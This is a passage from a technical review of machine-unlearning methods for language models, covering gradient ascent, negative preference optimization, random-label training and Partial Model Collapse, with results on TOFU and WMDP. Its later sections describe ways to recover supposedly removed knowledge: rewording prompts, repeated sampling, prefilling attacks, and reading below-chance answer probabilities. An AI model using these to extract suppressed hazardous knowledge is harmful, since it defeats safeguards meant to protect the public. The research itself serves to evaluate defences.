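To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a minimal model with two layers of weights. Each fact links a key, which represents the person and the attribute in question, to an answer. The key for fact $i$ is

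$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is a vector that all keys share, $e_i$ is a random vector specific to the fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. Keys in real text also have a lot in common, because many facts appear in similar sentences, such as "The hometown of [name] is [city]".

The first layer turns the key into a hidden state, $h_i = W_1 k_i$. A normalization step then rescales every hidden state to the same length, and the second layer turns the result into a probability for each answer.

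Each new fact $b$ has an error $\delta_b$, the gradient of its loss with respect to its hidden state. Training changes $W_1$ to reduce that error, and this also moves the hidden states of old facts with similar keys. With $n_B$ new facts, the hidden state of an old fact $a$ moves at the rate

$$\dot{h}_a = -\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_b (k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_B$$

where $\bar{\delta}_B$ is the average error over the new facts. The approximation works because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the overlap $k_b^\top k_a$ between any new key and any old one is close to $\alpha$. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is. All the old hidden states therefore drift in the same direction at about the same speed.

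The average error is large at first because the new answers all come from B's half. Every new fact shifts probability towards that half, and this shared shift also affects the model's answers for A's facts. If the new answers come from both halves, these shifts largely cancel.

### Why the drift reverses

Each hidden state has a shared part, which contains the drift, and an individual part, which identifies its answer. Normalization fixes the total length, so a larger shared part makes the individual part smaller. Early in fine-tuning, shrinking the individual part helps the model learn, because the individual parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Training therefore makes the drift grow.

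Later, the individual parts of the new facts point to the right answers, but the large shared drift interferes with them. Training then shrinks the drift to improve recall of the new facts. The old facts share the same drift, so their individual parts become readable again too. When Palit and colleagues removed normalization from the minimal model, the old facts never came back.

The reversal takes time because the model learns what the new facts have in common much faster than what is specific to each. The average error affects every hidden state with weight $\alpha$, while each fact's own error affects its hidden state with weight $1/n_B$. In the standard simulation, $\alpha$ was 0.5 and there were 128 new facts, so the average error had 64 times the weight.

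Slow erosion comes from the part that the approximation leaves out. The fact-specific vectors aren't exactly perpendicular, so each old hidden state also drifts a little towards the answers of whichever new facts have the most similar keys. When the minimal model got a fact from A wrong, it gave the answer of the closest new fact twice as often as that of a random new fact. The typical size of this individual drift is about

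$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{d}}\;\|\Delta W_\perp\|$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\|\Delta W_\perp\|$ is the size of the change in $W_1$ outside the shared direction. Only a small fraction of the total change reaches any one fact, which is why erosion is slow. Nothing in the equations pulls these individual shifts back.

### Restoring the facts directly

If the shared drift causes the collapse, removing it should restore the old facts. Palit and colleagues tested this in the minimal model by removing the part of the weight change that acts on the shared direction. When recall of A was at its lowest, this edit raised it from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, the same edit raised recall from 55% to 91%, and the remaining loss was erosion.

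The next test, on Transformers, subtracted the average change in answer scores across old facts about the same attribute. This raised recall at its lowest point from 53% to 99% in the model with the usual layers. In the attention-only model, it also removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

The hardest test used OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters that had learned its facts from ordinary text. It got 87% of 422 test facts right before fine-tuning. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned it either on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, or on real products and their manufacturers. They removed the single largest direction of change from each weight matrix in the model's main layers. As a control, they removed a random change of the same size.

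| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Largest direction removed | Random change removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

Recall of the invented people also partly recovered on its own, while recall of the real products kept falling. Palit and colleagues attribute this difference to hints in the products, such as that a car probably comes from a carmaker. They argue that these hints keep the shared direction useful for choosing an answer, so training does not remove it. This explanation is tentative because the two kinds of new facts also differ in other ways and the study covered only one pretrained model. The edit is better evidence, because it shows that most of the loss was reversible even where continued training never reversed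 it.

The edit also weakened the new facts, but it did more than return the model to an earlier point in training. When the edited model recalled 34% of the new product facts, it recalled 88% of the old facts. The unedited model had recalled only 73% of the old facts when it first reached 34% on the new ones.

### What this means for deliberate forgetting

An update that moves all old memories together may hide them while preserving the differences between them, so one correction can bring many of them back. If the update instead moves each memory in its own direction, it gradually erases those differences, and no single correction can restore the memories. Someone trying to remove knowledge would therefore want the second kind of update. This is an inference from Palit and colleagues' experiments on factual recall, which studied accidental forgetting of harmless facts. Dangerous skills also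 involve procedures and reasoning that a table of keys and answers may not describe well.

If the inference holds, training a model to give the same refusal to every question on a topic is a poor way to remove knowledge. The errors would all push towards the same response, which produces a strong shared drift. Accuracy could fall to zero while the facts stayed in place. Hinton and Plaut's experiments suggest that a little relearning might then undo much of the effect. In the minimal model, including 16 of the 128 old facts in the fine-tuning data raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%. Including them reduced erosion much less, raising final recall of the other 112 only from 54% to 62%.

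Moving memories together hides them only if the shift favours other answers over the old ones. When the new answers in the minimal model came from both halves, the old hidden states still moved together almost as far, but the push towards the wrong half was ten times weaker and recall declined only gradually.

In the Transformers, a higher learning rate (the step size in training) made the collapse deeper, but part of that extra forgetting later reversed. A developer who chooses training settings by how far accuracy falls could therefore hide more knowledge without removing more of it.

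Erosion would be more useful for removal, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't direct it at particular facts. It depends on chance similarities between old and new facts, so it can damage wanted knowledge as easily as unwanted knowledge. It is also slow. In the attention-only Transformer, the share of A's facts whose right answer still ranked first within its half fell only from 86% at the bottom of the collapse to 83% after 500 steps. A removal method would need to direct fact-specific changes at the unwanted material, and some unlearning methods try to do this by filtering the main shared directions out of their updates. Even then, eroded facts might be quick to relearn. The interventions in these experiments tested what hides a fact and didn't measure how much training it takes to restore an eroded one.

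## Raising the loss on dangerous material until the model breaks

The most direct way to aim training at unwanted knowledge is to run it in reverse. Gradient ascent takes examples from the forget set and moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Gradient ascent is used in the hope of undoing what the model learned from this material through gradient descent. But it doesn't retrace the original steps, because those started from different weights and alternated with steps on other data.

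### An objective with no floor

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. Gradient ascent amounts to minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \text{average over the forget set of } \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Ascent has no best set of weights to reach, because the loss rises without limit as the probability the model gives the text approaches zero. Ordinary training has a natural end, since its loss can't go below zero.

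The gradient doesn't shrink as the model forgets, either. In a simple classifier that multiplies its weights by an input $x$ and turns the results into probabilities, the gradient of $L_{\text{GA}}$ for the correct class is $(1-p)\,x$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. This is small when $p$ is near one, but it approaches $x$ as $p$ approaches zero, so an example that the model has already forgotten keeps changing the weights at full strength. Because other skills depend on the same weights, these updates lead to functional collapse.

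*Negative Preference Optimization* tested gradient ascent on TOFU. When the task was to forget two of the 200 invented authors, the model came closest to the filtered model at the sixth step and then got drastically worse. When the task was to forget ten, the model's utility soon fell to zero and it wrote gibberish.

The usual remedy is gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on the retain set:

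$$J(\theta) = L_{\text{GA}} + \lambda L_r$$

Researchers still use it as a baseline, for example in *TULIP* (2026). A common variant instead penalises the model when its next-word predictions on the retain set differ from the original model's.

Neither version puts a lower bound on the total loss. $L_r$ can't fall below zero, but $L_{\text{GA}}$ can fall without limit, so a large enough drop in $L_{\text{GA}}$ can outweigh any finite damage to retained skills. A larger $\lambda$ only delays this. The retain set also samples only some of the model's skills, and those it doesn't represent get little protection. *Negative Preference Optimization* reports a small synthetic test with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep. Under gradient ascent, the model's predictions on the retained kind of data drifted further and further from the filtered model's, with or without the retain loss.

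### Why the two goals conflict

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failure of gradient ascent to correlations between the forget set and the retain set. The clearest case is a forget set chosen at random. A filtered model, trained without those examples, does about as well on them as on other unseen examples, which for a good model is very well. Forcing errors on them therefore moves the model away from the filtered one.

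They also built a toy example with 14 points on a line, which a two-parameter network has to label as positive or negative:

| Position | Points | Label |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | Negative |
| 1 | 4 | Positive |
| 3 | 1 | Negative |
| 4 | 4 | Positive |

The best network gets 13 points right and misses the lone point at 3. Suppose it must then forget two of the four points at 4. Retraining on the other 12 gives almost the same network, which gets 11 of them right. Under gradient difference, however, the gradients from the two forgotten points exactly cancel those from the two kept ones, so the group at 4 no longer affects training. The network then fits the lone point at 3 and gets both kept points at 4 wrong. Later training on the retained data doesn't repair this, because the weights have settled in a local minimum, where every small change increases the loss.

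Mavrothalassitis and colleagues saw similar trouble in real image classifiers. They ran ascent at many settings, with and without training on retained images, and compared 100 unlearned networks with 100 filtered ones. Most runs either barely changed the network or broke it. For one forget set, some runs with retain training worked, but they took about a quarter as much compute as full retraining to remove 0.2% of the data. Ascent alone sometimes seemed to make the network forget ten random images, but only at the right learning rate and stopping point, which a developer couldn't identify without filtered models for comparison.

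Dangerous biology isn't a random sample of a model's training data, so the argument about random forget sets applies less to it. But forgetting it still conflicts with retaining closely related harmless biology. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that where the forget and retain gradients conflict strongly along one direction in a weight matrix, any update in that direction that helps one goal must hurt the other.

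Some methods look for a better compromise. One that Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe in *SoK* scales both gradients to length one before combining them:

$$g = \frac{g_r}{\|g_r\|} - \frac{g_f}{\|g_f\|}$$

Here $g_r$ and $g_f$ are the gradients of the ordinary loss on the retain and forget sets. A small enough step against $g$ lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. When their directions are nearly the same, $g$ is close to zero and the step barely changes either loss.

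### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps the idea of ascent but weakens each step as the model forgets. It comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one better ($y_w$) and one worse ($y_l$). DPO minimises

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

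averaged over the pairs. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability, $\beta$ is a positive setting and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. In unlearning there is a bad answer, the one in the forget set, but no good one. NPO therefore drops the first term. With $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the ratio of new to original probability, and a factor of 2 that sets the scale, the loss becomes

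$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\text{average of } \log\left(1 + r^\beta\right)$$

This loss has a floor, because it approaches zero as $r$ does. Its gradient is the gradient of ascent with a weight on each example:

$$W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}$$

For $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are:

| Ratio $r$ | Weight $W$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.18 |

The first step is thus the same as in plain ascent. The ratio $r$ is for a whole answer, so the last row is less extreme than it may look. If the answer has 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), a ratio of $10^{-10}$ means that each token is on average about a third as likely as before. The weight also differs between examples, so training slows on those the model has forgotten and continues on the rest. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stops slowing training and NPO becomes plain ascent.

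To see how much the brake matters, suppose that each step of plain ascent lowers the log probability of an answer by one unit. NPO then lowers it by $W$ units per step:

| Steps | Fall under ascent | Fall under NPO, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 100 | 100 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 |

*Negative Preference Optimization* proves a result for logistic regression on forget examples that have little in common. The weights' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. Logarithmic growth has no upper limit, so NPO slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

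### How NPO has fared

In 2024 NPO was a large improvement. The TOFU tests used Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 7 billion parameters. Forgetting counted as meaningful if the benchmark's statistical test showed no clear difference from the filtered model (a p-value above 0.05). When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only NPO methods passed. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's utility. Each method was scored at its best point in training, so ascent failed even with ideal stopping. After the researchers raised the weight on the retain loss, NPO also passed when forgetting 50% and 90% of the data.

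Later comparisons are less favorable to this method. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning trials each. It scored them on forgetting, usefulness and privacy. Privacy here means how closely a model resembles the filtered model under attacks that try to tell whether it saw the deleted text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score can drag it down.

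| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

SimNPO, which ranked first, is a simpler version of NPO that adjusts for answer length and needs no reference model. NPO and gradient difference ranked lower mainly because they forgot more than the filtered model did, which makes the deletion detectable. Detectable deletion matters for privacy but much less for weapons knowledge. Without the privacy score, the order of the three methods reverses. Dorna and colleagues warn that different ways of ranking give very different winners.

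The high score for gradient difference is also fragile. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) used a newer model with 8 billion parameters and found that gradient difference had an average utility of 0.36 when forgetting 5% of TOFU, compared with 0.63 for NPO. In another test, gradient difference had zero utility with all five random seeds (the numbers that determine the random parts of training), while NPO's utility was about 0.49. SimNPO's utility in that test was 0.66, but its forget quality ranged from 0.003 to 0.967 across seeds.

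NPO is gentler than plain ascent, but measurements in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) indicate that it also removes the targeted data less strongly. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) criticises NPO for being weak enough to leave unwanted knowledge behind. The gentler updates don't always prevent collapse, either. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) trained a model to forget books with a variant of NPO designed to resist relearning. After enough steps, the model's utility fell to nearly zero, as it did under ascent.

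### What a collapsed model does with its prompt

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, looked at what changes as a model forgets and then collapses. Their tool, UNPACT, removes one token at a time from the prompt and measures how much less likely the answer becomes:

$$C(x_i, y) = LP(x, y) - LP(x \setminus \{x_i\}, y)$$

Here $LP$ is the average log probability per token of answer $y$, and $x \setminus \{x_i\}$ is the prompt without token $x_i$. The answer depends most on the tokens with high scores. The tool doesn't use the network's attention weights, so "attention" here means only that the output depends on a word.

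Researchers tested six methods, including gradient ascent and NPO with retain losses, on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. When forgetting succeeded, the models had usually shifted away from the words they relied on before. On questions about news articles, the unlearned models relied on much the same words as before in 70% of the cases they still got right, but in only 35% of those they now got wrong. The gap was much smaller on WMDP's biology questions, where the figures were 24% and 18%.

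The researchers then recovered an average of 51% of the lost answers about news and 54% of those in WMDP by changing only the prompt. The WMDP figure probably overstates what the models still knew, because trying several prompts per question makes it easy to get a four-option question right by luck.

When training went on too long or lacked a retain loss, the models collapsed. Their output was nonsense, such as a row of dots, and removing any word from the prompt barely changed it. Zhang, Qian and colleagues think this happens because the loss penalises every token equally. In "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", only the name and "killed" are specific to the fact, but training also disrupts the model's use of "when", "did" and "get", which it needs for other text. This explanation is plausible, but they show the collapse through examples instead of measuring it across many prompts, and they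 didn't test whether leaving the common words unpenalised prevents it.

Other work fits their explanation. Ren and colleagues describe a finding that models lose less general ability when the retain set contains sentences with the same grammar as the forget set. Training on the retain set then repairs the model's predictions of the shared words while ascent damages them. They also describe methods that apply ascent only to selected tokens, such as those a trained detector scores as most relevant.

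### Random labels as deliberate interference

Another approach keeps ordinary training but has the developer train the model on random labels for questions it can already answer. The new training uses the same inputs as the old, so it should interfere strongly with what the model learned before.

Unlike ascent, this has a natural stopping point. If a question has two options and the label is equally likely to be either, the expected loss is

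$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. The minimum is at $p = 1/2$, where the push towards one answer cancels the push towards the other. The model should end up guessing, without any pressure to go further.

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tested whether such forgetting extends to new questions of the same kind. They used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and turned 19 tasks into two-option questions. These covered common sense, science, reading, mathematics, toxicity and language understanding. They first fine-tuned the model on up to 1,000 correctly labelled examples of a task, then trained it on the same examples with random labels. This second stage ran for up to 100 passes through the data but stopped early if accuracy on the test questions fell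 below 50%. To compare tasks, they computed

$$\text{forget ratio} = \frac{\text{accuracy after fine-tuning} - \text{accuracy after forgetting}}{\text{accuracy after fine-tuning} - \frac{1}{2}}$$

A ratio of 1 means complete forgetting, and 0 means none. The model learned to give nearly random answers on the training examples themselves, but results on new questions varied enormously:

| Task | What the model has to do | Accuracy after forgetting |
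|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 50% |
| RTE | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 50% |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions about a passage | 50% |
| PubMedQA | Answer questions about biomedical research | 63% |
| PIQA | Reason about everyday physical situations | 69% |
| SciQ | Answer science questions | 76% |
| MultiNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 79% |
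| ARC Easy | Answer easier school science questions | 86% |

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas conclude that language tasks are generally easier to forget than common-sense and science tasks. MultiNLI is an exception, although it tests much the same skill as RTE. The science results are discouraging for anyone hoping to remove dangerous biology knowledge, because the model could unlearn its answers to 1,000 questions and still answer similar ones.

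The researchers also trained the model on random labels for one task and tested it on another. The damage depended mostly on which task they tested. Performance on many tasks dropped more after training on another task's random labels than after training on their own. For example, after training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions well but began to guess about whether one sentence follows from another.

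They ruled out several explanations. Using 100 examples instead of 1,000 produced a similar overall pattern, although BoolQ stayed at 77%. Training on consistently wrong labels gave the same trends, as did using two other models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million). Difficulty didn't predict forgetting, since the model forgot the harder version of ARC more than the easy one.

Two properties weakly predicted how much of a task the model would forget. A task was easier to forget if its questions produced similar internal states, which suggests that narrow skills are more vulnerable than broad ones. Low confidence in the correct answers also went with more forgetting, though this conflicts with the paper's conclusion, which describes confidence as not predictive. Neither property predicted which individual questions the model would forget. Questions it learned first tended to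 be the last it forgot, but the correlation was modest.

To test whether the skills were still there, the researchers trained linear probes on the model's internal states to tell correct question-answer pairs from incorrect ones. The probes worked about as well after forgetting as before, even on tasks where the model now did no better than chance. Training on random labels had changed how the model turned its internal states into answers but left the information in those states largely intact.

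### Could the collapse itself be useful?

If gradient ascent continues until it destroys a model's abilities, the model stops showing the dangerous skill along with every other skill. A developer who would accept that could delete the model instead.

Collapse doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone. The older method LLMU ruined a chat model's ability to hold a conversation but lowered its WMDP biology score only slightly. UNPACT's results suggest one way this could happen, since a model that ignores its prompt can't use any knowledge still in its weights. A broken model may also do badly after brief retraining, which makes it easy to mistake for a robust one.

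*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) calls forgetting catastrophic if retained skills also suffer badly, and reversible if relearning nearly restores the lost skill. Developers want forgetting that is neither, which the paper describes as hard to achieve. Collapse is catastrophic by definition and might also be reversible. Collapse makes more sense as a trap that leaves the model working normally until someone retrains it for harm.

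The other option is to stop shortly before the model collapses. Zhang, Qian and colleagues saved each model at five points during unlearning and measured how many lost answers they could recover and how often the model gave irrelevant or nonsensical ones. When they used NPO with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, many answers were recoverable early on, and the model often produced nonsense by the end. Stopping in between was a partial compromise, but none of the six methods made the lost answers hard to recover while keeping the model reliably coherent.

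## Collapsing answers by training a model on its own output

Gradient ascent pushes a model away from one answer without training it towards another. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux et al., 2025) proposes Partial Model Collapse (PMC), which instead trains the model towards other answers it already sometimes gives. PMC is based on model collapse, the loss of variety caused by training a model on its own output.

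### How self-training loses rare outcomes

Suppose a model generates 100 examples and the next model learns only from those. An outcome with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so no later model can generate it. As Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, rare outcomes tend to disappear first, and if the process runs long enough, only one outcome is left. Larger samples slow this down but don't prevent it.

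They also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that, and so on. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text (lower perplexity means better predictions). Later generations were 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about church architecture, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When each round of training included a random 10% of the original data, performance got only slightly worse.

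Other researchers have found that keeping real data in training can prevent collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained a series of small language models, starting with simple stories. Error on test stories rose with each generation when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data, including the original stories. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023), Bertrand, Bose and colleagues proved that retraining is stable if the first model is good enough and each round keeps a large enough share of real data.

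Mixing real data with model output doesn't prevent collapse in every setting, according to a result by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues cited in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025). Some of the disagreement may come from how people define "model collapse". *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions, some of which conflict.

### Protecting some outcomes but not others

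If real data prevents a model from losing the outcomes it contains, a developer could keep real examples of everything except the unwanted outcome. Suppose a model generates three categories, A, B and C, and the unwanted one, C, makes up 30% of its output. The developer keeps 50 real examples, all of them A or B. In each round, the current model generates 50 new examples, and the developer refits it on all 100.

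If C's current share is $p$, the 50 new examples contain $50p$ examples of C on average, and the 50 kept ones contain none. The expected share after refitting is therefore $50p/100 = p/2$, so it halves each round:

| Round | Expected share of C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.0094 |
| 10 | 0.0003 |

C's actual share is always a whole number of examples out of 100, so the smallest value above zero is 0.01. For the average to be as low as 0.0003, C must have vanished by round ten in at least 97% of runs, and it can't come back in those runs.

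Scholten and colleagues state the general result as Lemma 1. Let $\pi_0$ be any starting distribution over categories, and let $D_C$ be fixed data that covers only the wanted categories $C$. Each round refits the distribution on

$$D_C \cup \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}, \quad x_i \sim \pi_t$$

Then $\pi_t(i) \to 0$ for every category $i$ outside $C$. The wanted categories survive because $D_C$ supplies them again in every round.

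They also worked out what happens without sampling error. If $\alpha$ is the ratio of kept to generated data and $p_r$ is the distribution of the kept data, then after $t$ rounds

$$p_t = \left[1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}\right)^t\right] p_r + \left(\tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}\right)^t p_0$$

With 50 kept and 50 generated examples, $\alpha$ is 1, which gives the halving in the table. More kept data makes C fade faster.

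In this example, the developer could remove C in one step by refitting on only the 50 kept examples. That doesn't work for sensitive questions put to a language model, because without a filtered model the developer has no examples of how the language model would answer if it had never learned the fact.

### How Partial Model Collapse works

PMC gets its replacement answers from the model itself. For each question in the forget set, it repeats four steps:

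1. Sample $n$ answers from the current model.
2. Score each answer by how much it differs from the original model's answer.
3. Choose one, with a preference for high scores.
4. Train the model on the chosen answer, and on ordinary question-answer pairs from the retain set.

In the main experiments, the score (or reward) is

$$r(x) = 1 - \text{ROUGE-L}(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the sampled answer and $y$ is the original model's answer. ROUGE-L measures how many of the words in $y$ also appear in $x$ in the same order. An answer with no words in common gets the maximum reward of 1. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of preferences, gives each answer a weight $w_i = e^{r(x_i)/\tau}$ and chooses it with probability

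$$\frac{w_i}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

A low temperature $\tau$ makes the highest-scoring answer more likely to win. The experiments simply take the highest-scoring answer, or the first one sampled if there is a tie. The full objective is

$$p_{t+1} = \arg\max_p \; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(q,x) \sim p_r}[\log p(x \mid q)] + \mathbb{E}_{q \sim p_f,\; \hat{x}}[\log p(\hat{x} \mid q)]$$

where $p_r$ now covers the retained questions with their answers, $p_f$ covers the forget questions, and $\hat{x}$ is the answer chosen from $n$ samples of the current model $p_t$. The first term preserves wanted knowledge, the second moves the sensitive answers, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

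This can work within a few rounds. Suppose a model gives its original answer with probability 0.95 and some unrelated answer otherwise. With five samples, the original answer is chosen only if all five samples are that answer, which happens with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. If training fits the chosen answers perfectly, the probability of the original answer falls to 0.77 after one round, $0.77^5 \approx 0.28$ after two, and about 0.002 after three. But if that probability starts at exactly 1, every sample is the original answer and training changes nothing.

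Scholten and colleagues stress that PMC needs no correct answers to the forget questions, which helps when a developer can't legally use the private data. But that data still guides training indirectly, because the reward compares each sample with the model's original answer. Before unlearning, their models' answers to the forget questions had ROUGE-L scores of 0.92 to 0.99 against the true ones.

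### What the theory guarantees

Theorem 1 states that, for every forget question, the reward approaches its maximum $r^*$ and stops varying:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_t(x \mid q)}\left[e^{r(x)}\right] \to e^{r^*}, \qquad \text{Var}_{x \sim p_t(x \mid q)}\left[e^{r(x)}\right] \to 0$$

The theorem needs three assumptions:

- **No approximation error.** The model sees enough samples to know the distribution of chosen answers exactly, and it can fit that distribution perfectly.
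- **Some initial probability on the best answers.** The original model must already give a maximum-reward answer some of the time.
- **No overlap between forget and retain questions.** The objective then splits into two separate problems, one for each kind of question.

The theorem assumes no approximation error, which rules out sampling error, the main cause of model collapse in Shumailov and colleagues' account. Without sampling error, a model trained on one random answer per question would not change. So in the theory, any change comes entirely from choosing among the samples.

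The proof relies on Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They studied image generators that retrain on pictures users have picked out. When the user chooses from a very large number of samples and $\tau = 1$, each round multiplies the probability of every answer by a factor that depends only on its reward:

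$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{Z_t}\; p_t(x)$$

Here $Z_t$ is the average of $e^{r(x)}$ over the current model's answers. Ferbach and colleagues showed that this retraining is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty for moving away from the original model, where the penalty gets weaker each round. PMC is therefore closer to preference optimisation than its name suggests. Ordinary collapse may still contribute, since Llama-3.2-3B's answers collapsed even with one sample per question, though later in training.

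The formula also implies that two answers with the same reward keep the same relative probability throughout training. In the limit, the model chooses among the maximum-reward answers in the proportions it started with, so PMC doesn't teach it what a model without the knowledge would say.

The theorem gives little reason to expect that the model will keep its wanted skills. It assumes that the answers to each question can be adjusted separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them. Interference between forget and retain questions is a form of approximation error, which the theorem assumes is absent.

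### Results on TOFU

Scholten and colleagues tested PMC on the hardest standard version of TOFU, in which a model must forget 20 of the 200 invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-12B, and compared PMC with gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, DPO and training the model to answer "I don't know". They left DPO and NPO out of the Gemma tests because of the compute required. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each method, running each combination five times on the two smaller models and once on Gemma.

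They measured forgetting by how little the model's answers overlapped with the true ones, on both the original forget questions and paraphrases of them. They measured utility by the overlap with true answers about retained authors, real authors and world facts. PMC gave the best trade-off between forgetting and utility on all three models. The other methods also made the models forget, but reduced utility more when they moved the models far from the originals.

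General benchmarks fell slightly in most cases:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 41.7% | 40.6% | 76.2% | 68.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.4% | 59.2% | 73.8% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.5% | 69.3% | 83.5% | 84.2% |

The "before" figures come from models that had not yet been fine-tuned on TOFU, so some of the loss may come from that fine-tuning rather than from unlearning. During unlearning, utility dropped sharply when the answers collapsed, then quickly recovered, so a developer who stopped training before the recovery would get a much worse model.

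After unlearning, the models typically invented an answer, wrote gibberish or said that no information was available. Llama usually collapsed to an empty answer, which earns the maximum reward because it shares no words with the original. In *A gentle introduction to collapse-based machine unlearning* (2025), Scholten and colleagues hypothesise that models say no information is available because such phrases are common in pretraining data. A different reward could penalise gibberish or empty answers.

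The models stopped producing the facts, but the tests didn't use TOFU's own forget quality measure, so they don't show whether the models came to resemble a filtered model. Scholten and colleagues argue that comparing with a single filtered model isn't enough, since two training runs on the same data can produce quite different models. They leave open whether PMC brings a model closer to one that never saw the data.

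### Asking repeatedly and forcing the first words

A model can avoid the right answer on its first try and still give it on a later one. To test for this, Scholten and colleagues took unlearned versions of Llama, sampled 100 answers to each question about the material to be forgotten, and kept the answer closest to the truth. In a second test, a prefilling attack, they also forced every answer to start with the same neutral phrase.

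Training on "I don't know" did well in the first test, but when the model couldn't begin with its usual refusal, it leaked much of the true answer to most questions. With DPO, the model gave the entire true answer to a few questions under repeated sampling alone. With PMC, the model's answers to almost every question had no overlap with the true answer in both tests.

This is better evidence than a single answer to each question, and it rules out the shallowest kind of suppression. The researchers attribute the result to PMC drawing fresh samples in each pass through the data, which changes many possible answers instead of only the first few words. But the collapse to empty answers pushes every forget question towards the same response, and experiments by Palit and colleagues suggest that doing this can hide facts without erasing them.

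### Clues left by other methods

A method that suppresses the correct answer too strongly can reveal it. Scholten and colleagues turned 84 TOFU questions into multiple-choice questions, with the correct answer reworded, and always chose the option to which the unlearned model gave the lowest probability. After NPO, this often found the correct answer when one option had a very low probability, but it didn't work after PMC.

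NPO also made words from the forget set less likely in unrelated text. Someone who wants a model to forget that John Doe is a carpenter still wants it to use the word "carpenter" elsewhere. The researchers measured the probability of these words in Wikipedia articles, using a model trained only on the retained authors for comparison. NPO lowered the probability by 0.12 on average, and some words went from near certainty to almost zero. PMC caused small changes that averaged about zero. Both tests used Phi-1.5, the smallest of the three models.

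Because of the multiple-choice leak, a score well below chance on WMDP's questions about dangerous knowledge would be a warning sign. Someone with a list of plausible answers could learn which one the developer wanted to hide, without retraining the model.

### A harder test on computer code

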